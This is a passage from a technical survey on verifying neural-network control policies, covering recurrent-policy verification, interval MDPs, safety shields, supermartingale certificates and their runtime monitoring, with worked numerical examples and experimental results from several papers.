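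But *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) points out that the number of memory states grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which restricts the method to small networks. If each memory unit has three levels, 4 units give 81 combinations and 16 units give about 43 million. The table is also a surrogate, so a proof about it may not hold for the original network. As with the rounded version of ACAS Xu, engineers could avoid this problem by deploying the table itself.

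### Which memories can occur

Every entry in Aurora's windows has a known meaning, so anyone can write down the rule that makes successive windows consistent. But a recurrent network learns in training how to encode its memory, and usually nobody knows what the numbers in that memory mean.

Suppose a network has two memory units. The first is 1 if the last reading was high, the second is 1 if it was low, and each is 0 otherwise. Real histories produce only (1, 0) and (0, 1). A verifier that bounds each unit separately also allows (1, 1), which would mean that the last reading was both high and low. The network never encountered this case in training, so it may well output a dangerous action, and the verifier would then report a violation that cannot happen.

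Marzari and Marchesini measured how much this matters. They trained policies to cross a grid without hitting obstacles and recorded which hidden states occurred at each location during training. From these records they trained a classifier, a second network that judges whether a given hidden state could occur at a given location. Their method, RNN-ProVe, draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts as feasible, and counts how many of them lead to a collision. They compared the result with a count over all the random hidden states:

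| Grid | Memory units | Violations among all hidden states | Violations among accepted hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% |

On the smallest grid, including hidden states that could never occur made the policies look about 17 times worse than they were. The team could determine exactly which hidden states were feasible on this grid, and a slower method that used only those states gave 1.44%, so the classifier worked well. On the largest grid, the slower method timed out after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second.

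These percentages give every accepted hidden state equal weight, however often it occurs, so they are not the chance of a collision in operation. The guarantee also depends on training having produced varied enough histories.

The stated error margins may also be too small. For the largest grid, the margin is 2.61 percentage points with 99% confidence, which is already over three times the estimate. The classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test cases, and it accepted only 12.7% of the random hidden states. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of all the random states, those mistakes would make up about 13% of the accepted ones. The proof behind the margin adds the classifier's error rate without adjusting for this.

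Transformers pose the same difficulty in another form. A transformer can look back over the history itself instead of relying on a fixed-size hidden state, so a verifier can easily require each history to extend the previous one by a single step. But the history keeps growing, and most conceivable sequences would never arise from this policy acting in this environment. A verifier that allows every sequence will therefore raise false alarms, but restricting it to sequences that resemble the training data may cause it to miss real failures. Marzari and colleagues add that attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs different parts of its history, is not piecewise linear, so methods designed for ReLU networks do not apply directly.

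## Faulty actuators and randomised policies: bounding the probability of failure

The worst-case proofs described so far must rule out every possible failure, however rare. That standard is too strict for a robot whose motor sometimes ignores a command, because the robot will usually fail if the motor ignores enough commands in a row. A useful guarantee for such a robot limits the probability of failure.

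*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies controllers with faulty actuators, the motors and other parts that carry out a controller's actions. Its method, MOSAIC, needs a trained network that picks one action in each state, exact equations for the environment, and a fault model. The fault model lists what can happen when the network picks an action, such as the action not happening at all, and gives each outcome a probability. The experiments used "sticky" actions, which have a 20% chance of happening twice in one time step.

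From a single starting state, the failure probability is simple to calculate. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps give at most 128 sequences, and the failure probability is the total probability of those that end in failure. But a range of starting positions contains infinitely many states. MOSAIC therefore groups states into boxes and splits each box into pieces until the network's action is the same for every state in a piece. For each piece, interval arithmetic gives one box that contains every state a normal action could lead to, and another for a sticky action.

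The real state could be in any piece of a box, so the analysis assumes the worst piece. This produces a finite MDP whose choices are pieces of boxes instead of actions. The highest probability of failure in this MDP is an upper bound on the true probability.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum that must stay upright and on a cart balancing a pole, for seven steps each. The pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states before refinement, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. For some of the pendulum's starting positions the bound was zero, so no combination of sticky actions can make it fail within seven steps from those positions.

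In MOSAIC's fault model, faults at different steps are independent, so the chance that all seven actions stick is 0.2⁷, or one in 78,125. If a worn motor instead stuck throughout one run in five, that chance would be 20%. An engineer could cover this case by adding the motor's condition to the state, but the guarantee would then apply to a different model.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose at random on purpose. The Turtlebot that turned right and left for ever would have escaped its loop sooner or later if it had sometimes picked another action. A network for such a policy gives each action a score zⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

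pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zᵢ)

These probabilities usually vary continuously from state to state, so splitting a region doesn't produce pieces in which they are constant. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bound them with intervals. The construction has five steps:

1. Take a region of states and use an optimisation solver to find the lowest and highest score that the network gives each action there.
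2. Turn the scores into bounds on probabilities. An action is most likely when its own score is highest and the other scores are lowest. If action A scores between 1 and 2 and action B between 0 and 1, the probability of A lies between e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5 and e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88.
3. If any action's interval is wider than a chosen limit, split the region and bound the pieces again. The program samples 1,000 states to find a cut that separates high probabilities from low ones.
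4. For each action, compute a region that contains every possible next state.
5. Continue from the new regions up to the step limit, and count any region that touches the unsafe states as a failure.

The paper's printed formula for step 2 mistakenly uses one minus the lowest score, instead of the lowest score, for the other actions. With two actions that both always score 0, this gives an "upper bound" of 0.27 for a probability of 0.5. The published results are sound only if the code uses the correct formula.

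The five steps produce an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single number. Bacci and Parker proved that the interval MDP's worst-case probability of failure within k steps is at least as high as the true probability for any starting state it covers.

### Solving an interval MDP by hand

Suppose a robot can be in the centre of a platform, at the edge, or on the floor, which counts as failure. Its transition probabilities lie in these intervals:

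| From | To centre | To edge | To floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The probabilities out of each state must add up to 1, so they cannot all take their highest values. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a quick way to find the worst permitted combination, which is to give every transition its lowest probability and then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the worst destination.

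From the edge, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. In the worst case, 0.2 of this goes to the floor, raising its probability to the upper limit of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to the edge, raising its probability to 0.3 as well, and the centre stays at its minimum of 0.4. From the centre, the worst case is a probability of 0.2 of moving to the edge and 0.8 of staying at the centre.

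Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of falling within k steps from state s. It is 1 on the floor, and elsewhere

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) Vₖ(s′)

where the maximum runs over all permitted probabilities.

| Steps | From the centre | From the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.126 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.441 |

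A robot that starts in the centre therefore has at most a 12.6% chance of falling within three steps. Assigning the spare probability in the opposite order gives the lowest possible chance, 2.2%. The true probability lies between the two, but the intervals do not determine where.

### What refinement can shrink

Bacci and Parker tested their 2022 method on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from hitting the car ahead, and controlling a pendulum with three actions. They varied the shape of the regions, the permitted width of the intervals, and whether the program saved time by merging a region into an earlier one that contained it.

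| Task | Steps | Lowest bound on failure | Highest bound on failure | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Ball, large range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0.63 | 30 to 111 |
| Car following | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 | 29 to 176 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 69 to 71 |

The policy and the environment are the same within each row, so the bounds differ only because of the abstraction. For the ball with the large range of starts, verification with rectangular regions took 30 minutes and gave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure. With octagons and all other settings the same, it took 33 minutes and proved that the ball cannot stop bouncing within 20 steps. The 3.1% for the car is also an upper bound, and the true risk could be much lower.

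The horizons are short because they were generally the longest the method could handle in three hours. A bound of 5.7% over six steps gives very little information about a pendulum that has to stay up for a minute.

In these experiments, the intervals have width only because states are grouped into regions. Each state has exact action probabilities, so smaller regions give narrower intervals but require more computation. Smaller regions would not reduce uncertainty about the environment itself, such as how often a robot slips on a particular floor.

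One interval can contain both kinds. Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, design controllers for systems with known equations and random disturbances of unknown distribution. They start from N recorded disturbances. To bound the probability of moving from one region to another, they apply each recorded disturbance to the whole starting region:

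- The lower bound is the share of disturbances that carry the entire region into the target, minus ε.
- The upper bound is the share that carry at least part of it there, plus ε.

The margin ε = √(ln(2/β) / 2N) accounts for the limited data, and the pair of bounds holds with confidence 1 − β. Suppose that out of 1,000 disturbances, 700 carry the whole region into the target and another 100 carry part of it. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.043 and the interval runs from 0.657 to 0.843. Splitting the region narrows only the gap between 0.7 and 0.8, and collecting 100,000 disturbances reduces only ε, to 0.004. The disturbances remain just as random in both cases.

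### A fixed unknown value or a new one at each visit

Papers on interval MDPs often describe the worst case as a game in which an adversary, called "nature", picks the probabilities within the intervals. The adversary is only a mathematical device, but the resulting bound depends on when it is allowed to pick them.

Suppose a robot crosses the same wet patch twice, and its probability of slipping is between 0.1 and 0.3 each time. If it slips the first time, it switches to a slow mode in which it cannot slip, so the task fails only if the robot slips on the second visit but not on the first. If the slip probability is a fixed unknown value p, the chance of failure is (1 − p)p, which is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the adversary can choose a different value at each visit, it picks 0.1 first and 0.3 second, which raises the chance of failure to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

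The right figure depends on the cause of the uncertainty. If the floor's friction is unknown but constant, 0.21 is correct and 0.27 is safe but pessimistic. If the friction may change between visits, for example because someone mops the floor, 0.27 is correct and 0.21 is too low. Regions of grouped states also need a calculation that lets probabilities change between visits, because a policy may return to a region at a different point, where its action probabilities differ. Bacci and Parker's calculation covers this by allowing a new choice at every step.

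The distinction often makes no difference. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that, for interval MDPs and similar models, the two versions have the same worst case when the goal is to maximise reward with no time limit and both sides use fixed rules that depend only on the current state. The result does not cover the wet patch, because failure there depends on what happened earlier. A model of the wet patch needs separate states for the first and second visits, and an interval MDP gives each state its own slip probability. A step limit can have the same effect. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats a finite-horizon problem as having a separate copy of every state for each step, so the adversary can set each copy's probabilities separately.

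The same loss can occur between places. Two patches of the same floor material should have the same slip probability, but an interval MDP allows 0.1 on one and 0.3 on the other. Researchers call a model "rectangular" if the choice of probabilities in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. Analysts accept this because it keeps the computation tractable. According to Suilen and colleagues, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time for rectangular models with convex sets of probabilities, but is NP-hard once the choices depend on each other. The extra combinations can only raise the upper bound on the probability of failure, so the guarantee remains sound.

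With randomised policies, it also matters whether the adversary sees the action before making its choice. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one action pays 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and the other pays 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. The adversary can set x anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it must set x before the action is picked, a policy that picks each action half the time earns 75 on average, whatever x is. If it sets x afterwards, it can reduce the average payoff to 55, whichever action was picked.

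### Removing the time limit

Many failures can happen at any time, and a bound for seven steps doesn't cover those that happen later. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) bounds the probability that a policy ever reaches an unsafe state. The systems it considers have whole-number variables, such as the number of blocks on a table, and known probabilities for the outcomes of each action. The network itself doesn't choose actions at random.

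A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as x + y ≤ 1. Predicate abstraction groups all states that satisfy the same predicates from a list. The method starts with one predicate, "the state is unsafe", and adds more whenever the abstraction produces a spurious counterexample.

In a worst-case proof, one path to an unsafe state is a counterexample. Here a counterexample is a set of paths from a starting state whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted limit. It can be spurious for four reasons:

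- The environment's rules make one of the paths impossible.
- The rules allow the path, but the policy would pick a different action somewhere along it.
- The rules allow every path, but not enough of them from the same starting state.
- The policy can follow every path, but not all of them from the same starting state.

The last two do not arise when a single path is enough. Suppose the limit is 30% and the abstraction contains two unsafe paths, each with a probability of 20%, so together they exceed the limit. But if one path exists only when the robot starts with three blocks and the other only when it starts with four, no real starting state has more than a 20% chance of failure. The method then adds a predicate that separates the two starts.

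Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of a planning task and a policy. The tasks were stacking blocks that may drop onto a table with limited room, sliding tiles around a puzzle, and delivering packages with a truck that may drop them. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per case, the method narrowed the failure probability to an interval at most 0.05 wide in 16 of the 32 cases.

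In ten of the 16 completed analyses, the probability of failure from the worst starting state is at least 95%. In the other six, it lies between 17% and 41%. Ten of the 16 unfinished analyses narrowed the probability only to between 10% and 100%, which is almost uninformative. In several of the unfinished analyses, the counterexamples consisted of more than 10,000 unlikely paths. The lowest upper bound in the study is 19%, so although the method can measure how unsafe a policy is, it has not yet certified one as acceptably safe.

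General-purpose probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five such tools, including PRISM and Storm. Only one configuration of Storm solved any case, and it solved just one, in 180 seconds, while the new method needed less than 80. The tools were not built for neural networks, and some had to use a rounded version of the network, so the comparison mainly shows that a straightforward translation is not enough.

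### Intervals estimated from data

Everything so far in this section, apart from the work of Gracia and colleagues, assumes that the environment's equations or probabilities are known. When they aren't, the intervals have to be estimated from observations. Such intervals can also describe how often a camera misjudges a position, but the simplest case is counting how often each action leads to each next state.

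*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to build a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. The method relies on Clopper-Pearson intervals. Suppose a robot slips 20 times in 100 attempts. The lower end of the 95% interval is the slip probability at which 20 or more slips would have a 2.5% chance of happening, and the upper end is the slip probability at which 20 or fewer would have that chance.

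| Attempts | Slips | 95% interval for the slip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.37% |

A model with 1,000 transitions needs 1,000 intervals. If each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, as many as 50 could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, the simplest method divides the 5% equally, so each interval may miss with a probability of only 0.005%. This makes the intervals wider. For example, if there were no slips in 100 attempts, the upper end of the interval would be about 10% instead of 3.6%.

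As with the drone in wind, this confidence is separate from the probability of failure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 95% confidence throughout but varied the limit on failure. In a version of the game Pacman, the shield had to keep the chance of being caught by the ghost to 5% or less. In a harder version with slippery floors, the limit was 50%.

Gracia and colleagues explain that 95% confidence means that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. If the intervals are wrong, the agent may exceed the 5% limit in game after game, and playing more games with the same shield doesn't average out the error.

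### How the shield decides

The simplest shields ban certain actions. This one gives the agent a budget, which is the probability of failure it is still allowed. At each step, the shield permits any random mixture of actions whose worst-case expected budget afterwards is no greater than the current budget.

Suppose the budget is 5%, and the agent can take a safe route with a worst-case risk of 1% or a quick route with a worst-case risk of 9%. It may take the quick route at most half the time, because 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit, as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. Nobody has to analyse the neural network, which can keep learning while the shield is active.

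The shield also only needs to model the part of the environment that affects safety. Pacman's maze has 28 free cells, so the coins alone can be in up to 2²⁸ arrangements. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, and without them the model has 4,624 states.

In the experiments, the team compared these interval-based shields with simpler ones that treat the observed frequencies as exact. The simpler shields often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when data were scarce. The interval-based shields stayed within the limit but earned somewhat less reward, a difference that shrank as the data grew. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case, so the method could not build a shield.

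The measured safety rates are weak evidence by themselves, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes would complete 15 without a failure about one time in five. The case for the shields depends on the proof, which relies on data from a simulator. The intervals account for the limited number of samples from that simulator, but not for differences between the simulator and the real world.

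### Transitions that nobody has seen

Counting can never show that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 attempts without a slip, the upper end of the interval is 0.37%, and more attempts bring it closer to zero but never to zero. This matters most for failures, which are often rare and unrecorded. If any state might lead straight to failure with some tiny probability, failure can be certain in the worst case over an unlimited time.

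Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem with an extra assumption. One version of their method takes as given which transitions are possible and estimates only their probabilities. The other assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the transitions already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other transition is possible.

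Suppose an action has led to the same next state in all of 100 attempts. With 95% confidence, that transition has a probability of at least 96.4%. If p_min is 5%, any other transition would have a probability of at least 5%, which is more than the 3.6% that remains, so the method can rule it out. If p_min is 1%, ruling out other transitions takes about 370 attempts that all lead to the same state.

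The user chooses p_min rather than estimating it from the data. A motor that fails once in 100,000 commands would violate both assumptions, and several hundred attempts would almost certainly not reveal the failure. The shield would then treat that failure as impossible, with a stated confidence of 95%.

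## Certificates for stochastic control without a time limit

Most of the multi-step methods so far follow the possible trajectories up to a horizon. A certificate is a set of states, or a function of the state, with a property that a verifier can check one step at a time, without following trajectories. If the property holds for one step from every relevant state, the guarantee holds for runs of any length.

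### A set that the system never leaves

The simplest certificate is an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.
- It contains no unsafe state.

A run that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never becomes unsafe. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter that starts at 0, adds 1 at each step and goes back to 0 after 3. No step leads out of the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, so the counter never exceeds 3.

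A statement can be true of every run and still fail as an inductive invariant. The counter never shows 5, but the set "every whole number except 5" contains 4, and a step from 4 leads to 5. The prover has to find a smaller set that also leaves out 4, or use k-induction, which works here because no state leads to 4.

With a neural network policy, each step depends on both the network and the environment. General-purpose solvers are too slow for the network, and network verifiers usually cannot express the environment, so Zhou and Tripakis use one tool for each. A network verifier bounds the actions that the policy can output for states in a rectangle, and a solver then checks that none of those actions leads out of the set. If the result is inconclusive, the program cuts the rectangle at its midpoints and repeats the check on the pieces. Each bound applies only to its own rectangle, which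 preserves the link between state and action.

The tests used policies that steer a point around a plane. The point has to stay in a rectangular safe region, and the candidate invariant was a slightly smaller rectangle inside it. For the largest network, with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the proof took about two seconds, or about five in a version where each move could fall short by up to half. A solver given the whole condition at once timed out after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer.

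For one network, with 128 neurons per layer, the program disproved the candidate by finding states in the rectangle from which the policy steps outside it. The policy may still be safe, since it may never visit those states and a different set might work. The researchers chose the candidate by hand, and the proof does not cover whether the point ever reaches its goal.

### A function that falls on average

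Random noise can make an inductive invariant impossible. If a gust, however unlikely, can push a drone out of any region, there is no useful set that the drone never leaves. Certificates for noisy systems therefore assign a number V(x) to each state x and limit how that number changes.

The idea of a certificate comes from control theory. A Lyapunov function decreases at every step until the system reaches equilibrium, so the states where its value is below any given level form an inductive invariant. A barrier function deals only with safety: its value is low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones, and the system's dynamics cannot take it from low to high.

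Noise can make V rise at any step, so the conditions apply to its expected value instead. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for systems that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. To prove that this happens with probability at least p, where p is below 1, their reach-avoid supermartingale V must meet four conditions:

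- V(x) is at least 0 in every state.
- V(x) is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V(x) is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε above 0.

### Where the probability comes from

If p is 0.95, V must be at least 1/0.05 = 20 in every unsafe state. Suppose each run stops when the system reaches the target or V reaches 20, whichever comes first. Let q be the probability that V reaches 20.

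V starts at 1 or less and its expected value never rises, so its average when the runs stop is at most 1. The runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20q to this average, and the others contribute at least 0, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. Similarly, a gambler who enters an unfavourable game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality. For any p, it limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state to 1 − p.

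The constant ε also ensures that, with probability 1, a run eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state and stops. V starts at 1 or less, cannot go below 0, and falls by at least ε on average at each step, so the average number of steps is at most 1/ε. At least 95% of runs stop at the target.

The guarantee also ends once the system reaches the target, so the system may later leave it and fail. If there is no target and the system has to stay safe forever, ε must be 0, and V is then a stochastic barrier function.

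*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example a random walk for which one can check a certificate by hand. The walk starts between 2 and 3, and each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, with every value equally likely. The target is 0 or below. If the walk passes 100, it gets stuck there and fails.

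The function V(x) = e^(x − 3) is a certificate for this walk. It is at most 1 at the start. One step multiplies its expected value by (e − e⁻²)/3, or about 0.86, so V falls on average from every position. Outside the target, V is above 0.049, so the average fall per step is at least 0.006. Beyond 100, V exceeds e⁹⁷, which is about 10⁴², so the chance of failure is less than one in 10⁴².

### Checking a network on a grid

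Nobody can guess such a formula for most systems, so Žikelić and colleagues train V as a neural network. They first train a policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then train V to meet the conditions at sampled states. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space and returns the states where they fail. Training resumes with those states added to the sample, and it can adjust both the policy and V. These steps repeat until the check succeeds or time runs out.

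The expected fall is the hardest condition to check because it must hold at infinitely many states. The verifier checks it only at the points of a grid, but requires a larger fall there so that the condition also holds at the states in between. How much larger the fall must be depends on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance.

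Suppose a state lies at most τ from a grid point, and let L_V, L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the dynamics. Between the grid point and the state:

- V itself differs by at most L_V τ.
- The policy's action differs by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together differ by at most (1 + L_π) τ.
- The next state then differs by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, and the expected value of V there by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π) τ.

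Adding the two differences in V gives a margin of τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1). If the expected fall in V is greater than τK at every grid point, V also falls in expectation everywhere between them. With L_V = 20, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, K is 80, so the expected fall must exceed 0.08 at each grid point when τ = 0.001. The verifier cannot calculate the expected value of V exactly, so it divides the range of the noise into cells and uses an upper bound on V in each.

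### The probabilities achieved

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three systems with two state variables each: a simple linear system, an inverted pendulum, and an agent that has to avoid two obstacles. They also tested whether it could repair policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. The table gives the highest probability that they could certify within three hours:

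| System | Normal initial training | Short training, policy then fixed | Short training, policy then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

These figures are lower bounds on the probability of success, and they depend on the search for a certificate as well as on the policy. The linear system had a higher bound after the shorter training, which would be odd if the bound depended only on how good the policy was. Still, a guarantee of 92.1% allows the pendulum to fail in about one run in 13, which would be far too often for most safety-critical uses.

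Higher probabilities are difficult to certify because V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the unsafe ones. In the pendulum task, these two sets are only 0.3 units apart, so V must be extremely steep when p is high. A steep V has a large Lipschitz constant, which requires a very fine grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, trained the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. For the pendulum's distances, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are:

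| Required probability | Network represents V | Network represents log V |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 3.3 million | 46 |

With this change and tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, Badings and colleagues certified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. They also refined the grid only where a finer grid could help.

The number of state variables remains a serious limit because, as with Bak and Tran's grid, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which develops certificates for continuous-time systems, says this partitioning of the state space is why the results of the discrete-time methods are mostly low-dimensional.

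### A second network to verify

A learned certificate is not a proof until someone has checked it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) points out that a learned barrier function may look sound on the training data but fail elsewhere. Marzari and colleagues write that methods with learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The verifier must show that a second network meets certain inequalities in every state, rather than show directly that the policy is safe over a whole run. This check must still account for the policy, because the expected fall in V depends on the action the policy chooses.

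Replacing the original question can be worthwhile because the new one concerns only one step, and a bad certificate can be retrained without changing the policy. But failure to find a certificate is weak evidence that the policy is unsafe. In the repair experiment, the three fixed policies may have been unsafe, or the training may have failed to find a suitable V.

### Tasks that never finish

Some tasks have no final target. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charging station for as long as it runs. Such requirements belong to a large class called ω-regular properties, which describe infinite runs.

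Henzinger and colleagues use two functions to certify stochastic control without a time limit. One gives an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves a safe region. The other shows that the system keeps returning to the required states as long as it stays in that region. Their method assumes that the dynamics, policy and certificate are polynomials. A solver finds the coefficients, so the method needs no neural network or grid.

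For the random walk, the solver found the safety function −9 + 5x/16. This function starts at about −8 and falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its possible changes in one step span less than 1. A standard inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 0 to e^(−8 × 8 × 5/32) = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. The walk therefore stays below 28.8 for ever with a probability of more than 99.99%. This bound is far weaker than the one from e^(x − 3), but a computer found the safety function and the function for the repeated visits in under half a minute.

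*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) presents a general way to extend certificates for properties that hold with probability 1 to properties that hold with lower probabilities. The method computes both upper and lower bounds. The kind of certificate that Henzinger and colleagues use may not exist even when the property is true.

### Noise that persists

Supermartingale certificates account for the feedback between policy and environment, because each condition uses the action that the policy takes in a given state and the states that may follow. Their guarantees also have no time limit, but they require detailed knowledge of the environment. The proofs by Žikelić and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly, and that the noise at each step comes from a known distribution and is independent of earlier noise.

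Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that methods such as neural certificates either need an accurate model of this kind or do not scale to large problems. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) relaxes part of this requirement by allowing noise of unknown distribution, but its guarantees cover only a finite time.

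Persistent noise can invalidate these proofs, just as a worn motor would invalidate MOSAIC's. Suppose the random walk draws its first number between −2 and 1 as before, then adds that same number at every later step. A steady crosswind or a badly aligned wheel could have this effect. The noise at each step still has the assumed distribution, so comparing the tenth step of many runs would reveal nothing wrong. But the draw is positive in one run out of three, and the walk then climbs at every step until it passes 100. This raises the probability of failure from less than one in 10⁴² to 33%.

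The proof fails because a supermartingale's expected next value, *given everything that has happened so far*, must not exceed its present value. When the noise is persistent, a step upwards means that the next step will go up as well, whereas with independent noise it gives no information about the next step.

Noise that persists for only a limited time can also push the failure rate above the certified limit. Suppose the walk draws a new number only every 100 steps. If it starts at 2 and the first draw is above 0.98, it passes 100 before the next draw. This has a probability of 0.67%, and a higher start makes it more likely. Henzinger and colleagues certified that the walk with independent noise fails at most 0.01% of the time, so the failure rate here would be at least 67 times the certified limit.

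One remedy, as with the worn motor, is to add the persistent quantity to the state. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) does this for systems with unknown but constant parameters. The walk's state would then consist of its position and its constant step, and V could depend on both. No certificate could cover all the starting states, because those with a positive step are certain to fail. The paper's algorithm can divide a parameter's range into a part where the property holds and a part where it does not, leaving a chosen fraction undecided. For the walk, the range would divide at a step of 0.

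In their formulation, the policy may also depend on the parameter's value. A real controller using such a policy would have to know or estimate that value, and an estimate can be wrong. So far, they have tested the method only on random walks.

### Monitoring a certificate in use

Engineers can also watch for signs that the model was wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that observes a single run and tracks the money of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and bets at each step that V will fall by less than the certificate requires. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler ever reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, the bets are unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the chance of an alarm is at most 5%.

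An alarm is evidence that the proof no longer applies, not that the system is in danger. In one example, a robot walks towards a target and slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which should fall by an average of 0.005 per step. If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 40%, the distance falls by an average of only 0.002 per step. This violates the certificate's condition, but the robot still reaches the target.

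The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. The monitor makes predictions from past observations, and the version that gave the most weight to nearby states usually did best. In a heating system whose building began to lose 12% more heat, it detected the change in all 50 runs, but half of those detections took more than 700 observations. In another system, weakening the controller's output by 5% violated the certificate at every step, but the same monitor raised an alarm in only 16 of 50 runs. For neural certificates produced with the logarithmic method, it raised an alarm in 43% of runs with altered dynamics when it tested only whether V was rising on average.

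## Aircraft taxiing by camera: the camera replaced by an image generator

Each of the 30 numbers that Aurora's network takes as input has a definition that a verifier can use. A controller that steers by camera takes pixels instead, and no equation gives their values. The dynamics can predict where an aircraft will be in a second, but the next image also depends on the light, the weather, tyre marks and where the painted dashes fall. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of how states produce images. One solution is to train a second neural network to generate them.

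### The taxiing aircraft

The usual test case is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. It taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport and has to stay within 10 metres of the centre line. Once a second, a network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates two quantities: the sideways position p, in metres from the centre line, and the heading error θ, the angle in degrees between the aircraft and the runway. A proportional controller, which is just a fixed formula, then sets the steering angle:

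φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the network places the aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back towards the middle.

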